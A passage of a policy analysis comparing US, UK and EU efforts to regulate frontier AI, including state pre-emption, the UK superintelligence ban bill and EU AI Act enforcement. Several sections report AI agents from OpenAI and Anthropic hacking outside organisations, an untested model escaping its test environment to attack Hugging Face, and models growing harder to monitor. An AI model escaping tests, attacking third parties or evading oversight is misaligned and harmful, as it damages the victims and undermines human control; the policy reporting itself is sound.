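Congress could pre-empt all of these state laws. The best-known attempt was the ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation in Trump's 2025 tax and spending bill. States that regulated AI would have lost access to $500 million in federal money for broadband and AI infrastructure, according to Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues in *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*. State attorneys general, state legislators and 17 Republican governors objected. Senate Republicans revised the bill to win over wavering colleagues, but the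 Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium hours before passing the bill.

The vote may not show strong support for rules on frontier AI, though some people read it as support for AI rules. Congress passed no frontier AI rules in the following 17 months. The vote did match public opinion in a poll that Eichen and colleagues ran that April, in which 58 percent of Americans and 54 percent of Republicans wanted strict regulation of AI. But the researchers don't claim to know what motivated senators.

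The other reading is that senators were defending the states' authority and the laws they already had, particularly those protecting children.

 

California and New York had not yet enacted their frontier AI laws, so the laws at stake mostly covered subjects such as deepfakes and insurance. State officials' letters to Congress also support this reading. When House Republicans tried to add pre-emption to the annual defence bill later in 2025, the California Attorney General objected that it would undermine the federalist system. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, stressed consumer protection and child safety in *Attorney General Phil Weiser letter to Congress*. In most areas he would prefer a federal standard that overrides state law, as long as states can enforce it, but he opposed blocking state laws before such a standard exists.

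The second reading fits the evidence better, though the two overlap, since a senator who wants to keep state child-safety laws does support some AI rules. Weiser's letter suggests that much of the opposition was to replacing state rules with nothing, so senators who voted against the moratorium could still vote for pre-emption if it came with real federal duties.

### The executive order and its missed deadlines

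More than 290 state legislators from both parties protested the attempt to use the defence bill to pre-empt state AI laws, according to MacKenzie's *290 State Lawmakers Urge Opposition to AI Law Preemption in the NDAA*. Supporters of pre-emption were still asking Congress for it in January 2026.

Meanwhile Trump tried to act without Congress. In December 2025 he signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and he threatened to withhold some federal funding from states with "onerous" ones. A president cannot override state law by issuing an order, so the rest of the plan depended on federal agencies. The Department of Commerce was to identify the onerous laws. The Federal Communications Commission would then consider a national disclosure standard that would override state ones, and the Federal Trade Commission was to explain when federal consumer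 law overrides state AI laws.

By June 2026 none of the three had delivered, as the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) complained. The order did not deter Democratic governors either. Hochul signed the RAISE Act the same month Trump issued the order, and Pritzker signed SB 315 seven months later. The White House had more success in Republican Utah, where it helped stop Fiefia's bill.

### A ceiling or a floor

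The national standard that the White House requested in March 2026 would override future state laws as well as existing ones. Proposals in Congress differ in how much they would leave to the states:

| Proposal | State laws it would override | What would replace them |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Laws regulating AI, for ten years | Nothing |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Laws on how companies build models, for three years unless Congress renews the clause | Federal duties, including outside verification |
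| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Transparency, audit and incident-reporting rules on catastrophic risk, with no time limit | Similar federal duties, plus emergency suspensions |
| Trahan's outline, November 2026 | Only laws that protect people less than the federal one | Stricter federal duties |

The June draft would have left alone state rules on how people use AI, as well as general privacy, consumer and civil rights laws. Trahan's office said the draft would replace the three frontier AI laws with federal rules and also override a California law on disclosing training data, according to Saxena. State legislators opposed even this temporary version. Their letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), opens with harms to children, workers, artists and consumers.

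The July bill would not let states exceed federal requirements. Illinois could no longer enforce its own audit rules, even if they turned out to be stricter than the federal ones. Trahan's November version would set a federal minimum that states could exceed, so New York could keep its 72-hour deadline if the federal one were longer, and California could add the shutdown powers that Newsom now wants.

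Supporters of a ceiling say companies need one predictable standard. R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations* (2026) calls temporary pre-emption a well-established way to provide one while Congress writes a lasting framework. State laws on frontier AI conflict little so far, because a company that meets the strictest version of each duty will mostly comply with all three. The conflict could grow if other states depart from the template. A Michigan bill, for example, would cover some models that cost as little as $5 million to train, according to CSIS.

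State legislators accept part of the argument for uniformity. California and Illinois stop their cities from regulating frontier developers. California's SB 53 also lets state officials accept a federal rule in place of state requirements if the rule is at least as strict, so companies could avoid some duplication without federal pre-emption.

A moratorium that puts nothing in place of state laws has little chance in a Congress that Democrats control. A ceiling is more plausible, because Republicans want something in return for new federal duties. But the states may not wait for a deal. In November Democrats won six more governorships, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more states, according to Lau and colleagues. If some of those states copy the Illinois law before Congress acts, companies will have more reason to want a national standard, and more state officials will have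 their own law to defend.

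## Why support in the British Parliament has not produced a law

Labour won a majority in July 2024 after promising binding rules for the companies that build the most powerful AI models. Yet by early December 2026, neither Keir Starmer nor Andy Burnham, who replaced him as prime minister that July, had introduced a bill to impose those rules. Labour had the votes to pass one, and a British government with a majority faces no filibuster, presidential veto or dispute with states over pre-emption, so the lack of a bill mostly reflects what ministers wanted.

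### How the promise weakened

Labour's manifesto promised "binding regulation". A few weeks later, in the 2024 King's Speech, the government said only that it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models, according to Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech*. Parliament then expected a draft bill at the end of 2024 and a consultation in late 2025, but neither had appeared by March 2026.

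In February 2025 The Guardian reported, citing anonymous Labour sources, that ministers had delayed the bill because they wanted to align with the Trump administration. The government's public tone changed the same month. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists" and announced the AI Safety Institute's new name, the AI Security Institute. He still acknowledged severe risks, describing the Institute's research into biological weapons, cyberattacks and the ways AI could undermine human control. He said security would help growth because businesses would use AI only if they could trust it, an argument that could justify a law as easily as a research institute.

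Ministers also argued that Britain already had rules. In October 2025 a peer asked what powers the government was considering over superintelligent AI that threatened national security. Baroness Lloyd replied on 12 November that its possible development "must be taken seriously" but that existing rules regulated AI, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Three weeks later Kanishka Narayan, then a junior technology minister, repeated the sentence about taking superintelligence seriously to an MP and said the Institute's role was to build an evidence base on the risks, Parallel Parliament records. Gathering evidence can be a first step towards a law, but the Institute had been doing it since 2023. The government had also weakened its argument about existing rules by indicating, according to Computer Weekly, that frontier AI was one of several areas that needed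 new primary legislation.

A shortage of parliamentary time explains only part of the delay. In April 2026 Parliament passed the Crime and Policing Act, which bans tools for making fake nude images of real people and lets ministers amend the Online Safety Act to deal with illegal content from chatbots. The Act took 14 months to pass, according to LBC's *Darren Jones says Westminster must get better at governing*. Starmer's government was therefore able to legislate on AI, and it chose to start with harms people were already suffering.

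Jones, then Starmer's chief secretary, complained in May about the "challenge of speed" in making laws but said he felt able to regulate in a "pro-innovation" way. By the autumn, with Burnham in office, he was calling on the United Nations to intervene in "the unsafe development of super intelligence". In an open letter to the prime minister and the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, he argued that governments must step in whether or not the warnings were genuine, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

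If The Guardian's sources were right, the delay in early 2025 was deliberate, as the growth-first view would predict. That view explains the following year less well, because ministers kept saying a law was needed but neither drafted one nor dropped the idea. If Labour had decided against regulation, it could have said so and ended the complaints about its broken timetable. The long indecision looks more like weak commitment to passing a law.

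### Sobel's bill to ban superintelligence

Much of the pressure in 2026 came from the Labour backbencher Alex Sobel, MP for Leeds Central and Headingley. On 8 September he introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short speech in favour of a new law. The campaign group ControlAI wrote the bill with help from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, according to the group's *UK ASI Draft Bill*.

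ControlAI's draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines superintelligence by the damage it could do. It covers an AI system that "can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" because it is able to neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert or render ineffective the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The definition does not consider intelligence, so it could ban a specialised hacking system but would allow a system that outperformed every scientist, if that system posed no threat to the state. The Sanders bill in the US Senate, by contrast, includes systems that exceed human cognitive ability.

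No developer could safely find out whether a finished system was able to defeat the police and the army. The draft therefore also controls three kinds of "precursor", meaning things that bring such a system closer:

| Precursor | What it includes | What the draft would do |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | Computing power for AI | Make designated suppliers record who uses it, how much and for what |
| Skills | Hacking, harmful manipulation of people, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology, all without meaningful human direction | Require developers to take precautions against improving these skills |
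| Accelerants | AI research that AI systems largely direct themselves | Ban it |

Under the draft, individuals who developed or operated a superintelligent system could go to prison for life. Companies could be fined £18 million or 10 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, and courts would normally have to order the models involved to be destroyed. The same penalties would apply to deliberately pursuing an accelerant.

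The ban on accelerants would probably affect companies first, because they already use AI to help build their next models. Under the draft, a company could still do this if a person specified or approved the objectives and methods before each important stage. If its AI agents chose the next experiment themselves and ran it overnight, the company might be committing a crime. The distinction is clear enough in principle, but inspectors would need detailed records of who had decided what. Inspectors could enter a company's premises, demand documents and test its systems without letting the company watch.

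The skills provisions would also cover some defensive work. A security company that trained an AI to find weaknesses in systems by breaking into them independently would be improving a listed skill. Doing so on purpose would count as facilitating the development of superintelligence. The draft also binds the Crown, so the intelligence services would have no general exemption.

The Home Secretary could issue an emergency direction if one of the listed skills was nearing a level that posed a material risk to national security, even if the company had broken no rule. The direction could halt an activity or the use of a system for up to six months, twice as long as the FRONTIER Act's longer suspension. Ministers could renew it if they gave Parliament their reasons.

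The draft would not apply to work done wholly outside the United Kingdom. Its criminal penalties would therefore matter most to companies with research teams in Britain, such as Google DeepMind, and would not affect most American and Chinese development. To address this, the draft would require the government to seek a worldwide ban and to convene or co-convene a ministerial meeting on the subject every six months. The American and Chinese governments could still refuse to agree to a ban.

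The second reading of Sobel's bill, the stage at which MPs debate a bill's principles, was set for Friday 13 November. MPs almost certainly did not debate it. Bills introduced under the Ten Minute Rule wait behind other private members' bills, and the Commons usually runs out of time before it reaches them. Six days later, Ben Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP, led a debate on regulating advanced AI. *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) describes it as the first on the subject in the Commons chamber, which would be wrong if MPs had already debated Sobel's bill.

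In his debate, Lake called for binding rules on the most powerful systems. Backbench debates do not change the law, and the Commons did not hold one on this subject until more than two years after Labour's promise.

### Who supported stricter rules

On 11 September, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Burnham asking him to back Sobel's bill and seek an international agreement through the G20, the group of major economies that Britain will chair in 2027. According to Stan, the signatories included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. They ranged from John McDonnell on the Labour left to Zac Goldsmith, a former Conservative minister.

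About 70 MPs and peers signed the letter, roughly 5 percent of the total, compared with 9 percent for ControlAI's earlier statement, which asked only for binding regulation. ControlAI published the letter only three days after Sobel introduced the bill, so some supporters may not have had time to decide whether to sign. Even so, the lower number would make sense if some politicians favour regulation but not a ban.

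The former ministers make the letter more credible because they know what a government can realistically do. But they no longer have to defend a budget or face an angry American president, so supporting a ban is easier for them than it would be for Burnham.

A broader group of parliamentarians wanted a law of some kind. In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a cross-party committee of MPs and peers that Sobel chairs, called for an AI bill and a single regulator. Regulators cannot test AI systems before release or block any that pose an unacceptable risk, according to the committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*. The AI Security Institute has no statutory powers, and developers work with it voluntarily.

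Legal Cheek's *MPs call for new AI law to protect human rights* (2026) describes the committee's plan, under which high-risk systems might need approval before release and the law could ban some uses altogether. This is a strict proposal, since requiring approval before release is a kind of licensing. But the committee was mainly concerned with privacy, discrimination and people's ability to challenge automated decisions. A member could have supported the plan out of concern about biased software for screening job applicants, without accepting that frontier AI might escape human control. The report is therefore good evidence of support for an AI law, but weaker evidence of support for regulating the risks of advanced AI.

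Another parliamentary committee asked about severe risk more directly. After the attack on Hugging Face, the committee's chair asked the government, in a letter published by UK Parliament, whether voluntary commitments by frontier companies were still enough or whether it was considering new legal duties. The chair also asked whether the reporting requirements for such incidents were adequate.

### Why ministers refused a ban and a shutdown power

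The government had rejected the ban by the day Sobel introduced it. But *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the government was "exploring" narrower measures against risks to national security. The government's later statement that the bill was "not the right approach" therefore left room for a milder law. A minister could reasonably support compulsory testing and still object to life sentences for research that companies have already begun.

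Ministers also refused an amendment from Sobel that would have created emergency shutdown powers without banning anything. The amendment, new clause 12 (NC12), described superintelligence as AI that could endanger national security by itself, evade human oversight and destabilise international relations, according to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. This definition looks narrower than the one in Sobel's bill because it requires international effects as well as a threat to Britain.

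Members of the House of Lords proposed similar powers in amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, a government bill. The amendments would have let a minister order, as a last resort, the shutdown of an AI system or data centre that posed a catastrophic risk to critical infrastructure, national security or human life. The Cabinet Office told the BBC that Britain could not "simply turn AI off" and that blocking access would not stop people from developing or misusing a system elsewhere, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026).

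The Cabinet Office's objection holds for a model that runs only in another country, but it is much weaker for a dangerous system in a British data centre, where an order to switch off the power could work. The government already accepts that it can regulate data centres, since its own bill extends cyber security rules to them. A better reason for caution is that a shutdown could also cut off hospitals and banks that depend on the same data centre.

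The Lords could still pass the amendments without the government's support, but the Commons could then remove them. No shutdown power had become law by early December.

### What Burnham promised on 30 November

Two events in late November pushed AI up Burnham's agenda. A cyberattack forced the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits, to take services offline. On 29 November the AI Security Institute wrote to him about the growing risks from frontier AI, according to Nation.Cymru's *Plaid Cymru MP urges Burnham to push for global AI safeguards*. The next day he read out parts of the letter to the Liaison Committee, whose members chair other committees of MPs.

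The Institute's officials wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence of this accelerating. They said it was "highly uncertain" how far this would go, including whether AI could eventually build more capable AI without human involvement. They believed that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, but were "highly uncertain" about that too, according to LBC.

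The officials also judged that current safety techniques had significant limitations, and that no reliable evidence showed they would be adequate for substantially more capable systems, according to Head Topics' *UK PM Burnham warns AI could outpace human control*. This point does not depend on the forecast about self-improvement, because companies would still lack that evidence even if AI progress slowed. Uncertainty about the forecast is therefore a poor argument for waiting, although it is a reason not to treat Burnham's "tipping point" as an established fact.

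Burnham asked for international agreement on four "guardrails":

- People should keep control of AI systems, know when something is going wrong and be able to step in.
- Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts should be able to check whether developers are managing the risks.
- AI should serve the public good and stay out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

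He wants G20 leaders to adopt these as a "Manchester Compact". They will meet in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out his other commitments, only one of which involves a new British law:

| Commitment | Who has to act | New legal duty in Britain? |
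|---|---|---|
| Put AI safety at the top of the G20 agenda and seek the Manchester Compact | G20 governments | No |
| Publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami | AI Security Institute | No |
| Set up a cabinet committee on AI, with Burnham as chair | Ministers | No |
| Offer the Institute's expertise to other countries | AI Security Institute | No |
| Ask AI companies to be transparent and work with the Institute | AI companies | No |
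| Pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Essential services, data centres and IT providers | Yes, but not for developing AI models |

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would make organisations such as hospitals and energy companies report serious attacks within 24 hours, with larger fines for those that fail to meet its requirements. Burnham also promised an amendment committing the government to review whether its own services should follow the new rules. If an AI agent broke into a hospital's computers, the bill would require the hospital, but not the company that built the agent, to report the attack.

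The four guardrails therefore remain requests. Burnham did not revive the promised frontier AI bill, even though Parliament could write several of his aims into domestic law without waiting for the G20. For example, it could require companies that offer their models in Britain to report incidents and undergo audits, as Illinois has done.

Burnham has a practical reason to prefer an agreement among the main AI powers. Companies based in the United States and China lead frontier development, as Nation.Cymru's *Tech tycoons must not be allowed to ‘let rip’ with AI* notes, and they might withhold new models from a country with stricter rules. An agreement would remove much of that risk. But G20 declarations are not binding, and Trump opposes international control of AI, so the compact may be weak or never be signed. According to Head Topics, the prime minister acknowledged that the world could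 not wait until the summit to act. A domestic law on incident reports would have given him something to show other governments in the meantime.

Burnham's change of emphasis fits the event-driven view. The Financial Times wrote that AI had seemed a "largely peripheral" issue for him when he took office, and Tom Ough argued in UnHerd that it took the attack and the letter to get him "truly exercised" about it. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes both. Burnham told MPs that the speed and nature of the attack indicated that the attackers had used AI tools. He also said the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Unsurprisingly, the one binding measure he promised deals with cyberattacks rather than loss of control.

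The new cabinet committee could change this, because a prime minister who chairs a committee can settle disputes between a department that wants a bill and one that fears its effect on investment. But Burnham described the committee's purpose as unlocking AI's opportunities as well as managing it safely, so ministers can use it to weigh growth against safety with neither given priority in advance.

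### What Britain has paid for

The government has done more to fund AI safety than to legislate for it. The AI Security Institute's budget is roughly $80 million a year, about eight times that of its American counterpart, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, based on figures from the Associated Press (2026). The American economy is seven or eight times as large as Britain's, so Britain spends around 60 times as much relative to the size of its economy. The comparison covers only these two bodies, not any testing by intelligence or defence agencies.

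In its autumn 2026 Budget, the government announced another £120 million for the Institute to develop standards against AI risks, according to Nation.Cymru. At recent exchange rates this is about twice the Institute's current annual budget, though the government may spread it over several years. The same package includes £60 million for a fund that backs British AI companies and £60 million for contracts to use AI in areas such as the National Health Service. OpenAI and Anthropic will contribute up to £200 million to a new biosecurity laboratory, twice the government's share.

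Narayan, now AI minister in the Cabinet, rejects both leaving AI to "tech barons" and refusing to build it. The spending fits that position because it pays for both safety research and faster adoption. It also avoids the conflict a law would create. A company may welcome a well-funded government laboratory that tests its models for free, but still oppose giving that laboratory the power to delay a release. The Institute can advise a developer that its precautions are inadequate, but has no legal power to make it improve them.

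## Whether the European Union still backs the rules it passed

In 2024 the European Union passed the AI Act, a binding law for the companies that build the most powerful AI models. British ministers have so far only promised such a law. The EU amended the act in June 2026 and postponed many of its duties, but the ones that address severe risks from frontier AI stayed in force. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies that breach those duties. By early December it had sent developers several rounds of questions but, as far as public reporting shows, had not fined anyone.

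### Which models the frontier rules cover

The AI Act puts some duties on every developer of a general-purpose AI model, one that can do many different tasks, and heavier duties on developers whose models pose "systemic risk". A model falls into this category if its abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that they do once the developer has used more than 10^25 operations to train it. The developer then has two weeks to notify the Commission, and can try to show that the model does not pose systemic risk. The Commission can also add models trained with fewer operations to the category.

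Developers of these models must also:

- evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave
- assess and reduce the systemic risks they could pose in the EU
- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay
- protect the models, and the computers that hold them, against theft and attack

The European rules cover risks such as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control and cyberattacks, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). They also cover harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, which go beyond the severe harms that most American frontier bills address.

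The AI Act is stricter than California's SB 53 because it requires developers to reduce risks, while SB 53 sets no standard for their precautions. But European developers mostly assess their own models, and the Act does not require the yearly outside audit that Illinois requires.

It is easy to confuse "systemic risk" with "high risk", which the Act uses for something else:

| | Models with systemic risk | High-risk uses |
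|---|---|---|
| What the rules cover | The most capable general-purpose models | AI for sensitive purposes such as hiring, credit scoring or policing, or as a safety component of a regulated product |
| Who has most of the duties | The model's developer | The company that sells the finished system |
| Example of the danger | A model helps someone make a biological weapon | Biased software rejects a job applicant |
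| Who enforces the rules | The Commission's AI Office | Mostly national authorities |

A politician can want to delay the rules on hiring software and still support strict duties for frontier developers.

### How the duties survived French, German and Italian resistance

The Act nearly passed without the frontier duties. In November 2023, while Parliament and the Council were negotiating the final text, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper opposing binding rules for foundation models, the usual term then for general-purpose models. They proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct, at first without penalties, and wanted the law to regulate the uses of AI rather than the technology. France and Germany each had a start-up to protect, Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha respectively.

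The three countries have nearly half of the EU's population. Blocking a law in the Council takes at least four governments representing more than 35 percent of the population, so the three needed only one ally to do it. But in December the negotiators agreed on binding duties for the most capable models and kept a code of practice as a way for companies to show that they comply.

Ambassadors from all 27 member states approved the text in February 2024. Parliament adopted it on 13 March by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, and the Council gave its final approval on 21 May. The law also covers police cameras and medical devices, so these votes are weak evidence of support for the frontier duties alone. The joint paper is better evidence of what the three governments thought about those duties. It fits the growth-first view, although the three accepted a compromise they might have been able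 to block.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law amending the AI Act, on 19 November 2025, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). In the European Parliament, Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right European People's Party, and Michael McNamara, an Irish liberal, steered it through the committees. Agence Europe's *EPP and Renew Europe take over task of simplifying AI Act* (2026) reported their appointment. Governments wanted the changes too, and the Council, which represents them, called the law a "decisive step towards a more competitive European Union" when it announced the law's adoption.

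Parliament and the Council hurried because companies were due to start complying with the high-risk rules on 2 August 2026, before the technical standards explaining how to do so were ready. Agence Europe's *Provisional agreement on digital omnibus gets green light* says both institutions made it a priority to finish before that date. The main changes were to the timetable:

| Part of the AI Act | Original date | Date after the omnibus |
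|---|---|---|
| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk systems built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Ban on AI that makes non-consensual sexual images or child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| Enforcement of the duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | No change |

The omnibus also removed overlapping safety rules for machinery. But apart from the delays, it gave companies less relief than expected, according to the Swiss legal commentary *Digital Omnibus on AI auch im Rat verabschiedet* (datenrecht.ch, 2026).

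The ban followed a scandal over Grok, the AI tool on Elon Musk's social network X. The Commission began investigating X in January 2026, after manipulated sexual images appeared there, and Parliament and the Council had agreed on the ban by 7 May. EU legislators can therefore act within months of an incident, at least when a suitable bill is already before them and few politicians would defend what they are banning.

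### Who voted for it

Parliament approved the omnibus on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. HowTheyVote.eu's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* breaks the result down by political group:

| Group | Political leaning | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European People's Party | Centre-right | 167 | 0 | 1 |
| Socialists and Democrats | Centre-left | 114 | 4 | 11 |
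| Renew Europe | Liberal | 57 | 0 | 11 |
| Greens/European Free Alliance | Green and regionalist | 35 | 2 | 9 |
| European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR) | Right | 13 | 0 | 62 |
| Patriots for Europe | Far right | 20 | 6 | 51 |
| Europe of Sovereign Nations | Far right | 0 | 0 | 22 |
| The Left | Left | 8 | 31 | 2 |
| Members without a group | Various | 9 | 14 | 5 |

Three groups on the right supplied 135 of the 174 abstentions. Pisonero Hernández's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* reports that all three thought the omnibus did too little to simplify the AI Act, so most of these members were probably not abstaining to defend the Act. In March the ECR had supported Parliament's draft in committee but warned that Europe needed more help to compete, according to the ECR Group's *ECR backs AI Omnibus but warns*. By June it was dissatisfied and proposed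 amendments to the final deal, but Parliament never voted on them because a majority supported the compromise.

The Greens and The Left objected for the opposite reason. They saw no need to reopen the AI Act and said the EU had "yielded to blackmail". The Left mostly voted against the omnibus, but 35 of the 46 Greens who took part voted for it, perhaps because they welcomed the new ban. So some members who voted for the omnibus may have disliked the delay, and some who abstained may have wanted to cut much more.

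The split by country looks quite different, as the ten largest delegations in HowTheyVote.eu's breakdown show:

| MEPs from | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 66 | 11 | 13 |
| France | 7 | 9 | 57 |
| Italy | 36 | 4 | 32 |
| Spain | 41 | 5 | 10 |
| Poland | 27 | 1 | 19 |
| Romania | 20 | 0 | 7 |
| Netherlands | 20 | 6 | 3 |
| Belgium | 14 | 3 | 4 |
| Sweden | 19 | 2 | 0 |
| Czechia | 17 | 0 | 2 |

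The French result is the strangest because National Rally, the largest French party in the Patriots group, holds only about 30 seats and so cannot account for all 57 abstentions. Grégory Allione, a French member of the liberal group, also abstained, although most of his group voted in favour.

MEPs do not vote on behalf of their national governments, so none of this shows what the French, German or Italian governments wanted. Governments vote in the Council, which adopted the omnibus on 29 June, according to the Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2026). Adoption required a qualified majority, so at least 15 of the 27 governments must have supported it.

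### A retreat, or a delay that spared the frontier rules

Critics can fairly call the omnibus a retreat. The EU reopened a law less than two years after passing it, before companies had to obey much of it, and justified the change partly by the need to compete. People whom AI systems wrongly reject for jobs or loans will wait 16 more months for protection. The EU could postpone the rules again if the standards are still not ready in late 2027.

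Defenders of the delay can reply that the postponed duties remain in the law. A company cannot easily follow a rule before anyone has written the standard that explains it. Parliament also rejected the deeper cuts that some groups wanted.

The defenders have the better argument on AI risk regulation. The omnibus did not change when enforcement begins for frontier developers, although legislators were already amending the law and were willing to move other dates. A government that objected to frontier rules in principle, as the White House does, would have used the opportunity to delay enforcement.

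Leaving the frontier rules alone may not have taken much political courage, however. The high-risk duties affect many European companies that sell or use AI, while the frontier duties apply to a few developers, most of them American. Politicians who put growth first could therefore help businesses at home without changing the frontier rules. Keeping those rules did risk friction with Washington, which also objects to European rules on American companies, but few European voters work for the developers affected. Support for the frontier rules would be tested more if a European developer said they were holding it back, as Mistral's supporters did in 2023.

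### Which companies signed the code of practice

Frontier developers can show that they comply with the Act by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI had signed the code by July 2026. X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

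On severe risk, X's partial signature commits it to nearly as much as a full one would, because the chapters it didn't sign are about transparency and copyright. Meta has the same legal duties as its competitors, but will have to persuade the Commission that it meets them without relying on the code. In 2026, more than 180 organisations signed a separate code on labelling AI-generated content.

### What the Commission can do, and what it has done

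The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could not penalize companies for violating them. Now it can demand documents, test models itself, order a company to correct a problem and fine it up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, whereas California's maximum penalty is $1 million for each violation. The 7 percent maximum mentioned in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* is for companies that use AI in ways the Act bans.

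The Commission can also keep a model off the European market, as Stan (2026) explains in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. That would probably be a greater threat to a large American developer than a fine.

To use these powers, the AI Office is hiring 38 more people and has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that a panel of 60 independent experts will advise the office. The extra staff will have to monitor developers from Silicon Valley to China, as well as new companies.

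The powers took effect less than two weeks after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on Hugging Face. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small European technology companies, complained that Europe had responded to the attack with "silence". But on 31 July, Commission officials told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic had each briefed them before making their incidents public.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to the 24th, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the 29th. One set went to developers of advanced models and covered security, independent testing and how they monitor models already on the market. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries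 of their training data. The Commission can fine a company that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, and can evaluate the model itself if the answers aren't sufficient.

In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents had hacked outside organisations. Both companies had reportedly handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. This account of the report comes from Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), and her publication had not verified the report. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed on 14 October that enforcement had begun and that requests had gone out, but she did not name the companies.

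In November, the Commission asked both companies for more information about how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict AI rules, summarises the questions.

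The Commission used its new powers to ask questions more than once, and it put them to two of the best-known American companies while President Trump was threatening the EU over a fine on Google. This is stronger evidence of support than another speech, but asking questions is the easiest way to use those powers, and an order to change how a company tests its models would be stronger evidence still.

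### Whether the Act covers a model that escapes a test

The Commission may have trouble punishing anyone for the summer's attacks. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. The attack on Hugging Face began during a test of a model OpenAI had not released, so some lawyers think the Act does not apply to it.

Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes, in Italian, a Commission official with a different interpretation. The official agreed that the rules don't apply during testing. But the official said the Act applies if a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market, and that this had happened with Hugging Face.

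This interpretation makes practical sense, since a law on loss of control would be of little use if it exempted systems that had escaped control, but it is harder to find in the text. The exemption ends when a company puts a model on the market, and a company doesn't do that when its agent breaks into someone else's computers. The Commission's case would be stronger for a model already on sale in Europe when it misbehaved, because the company's duties for that model would already have begun.

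If a court sided with the companies, the EU's rules would not cover unreleased models, which the AI Kill Switch Act in the US Congress also leaves out. California's law would be better on this point, despite its small penalties, because it makes developers report on risks from models they use internally. The EU could close the gap with a short amendment, but reopening the EU's AI Act again would also give the groups that wanted deeper cuts another chance to get them.

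### What European leaders have said since the summer

Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission president, called for slower development of frontier AI in her annual State of the Union speech on 16 September. "The dangers of self-improving models are becoming ever more apparent," she said, according to Eunews' *AI and climate* (2026). She cited the Hugging Face incident and said that the heads of leading AI companies wanted to slow down too. She called the AI Act crucial, but the new steps she announced against the danger were "partnerships and a meeting", in the words of Help Net Security's *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers* (2026). At the meeting, the main AI laboratories would discuss how the EU could support their own efforts to slow down.

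In the speech, von der Leyen also promised new programmes to spread AI in healthcare, transport, farming, manufacturing, defence and space, and said Europe could profit most from the technology without building the leading models. Soares and Jahangir (2026), in *What Von der Leyen’s State of the Union Means for Europe’s Tech*, call this a major shift from 2025, when she had described European AI as essential to the continent's independence. The shift may help explain why she could call for a slowdown. If Europe expects to earn its money by using AI, slowing down the companies that build frontier models would cost it less than it would cost the United States.

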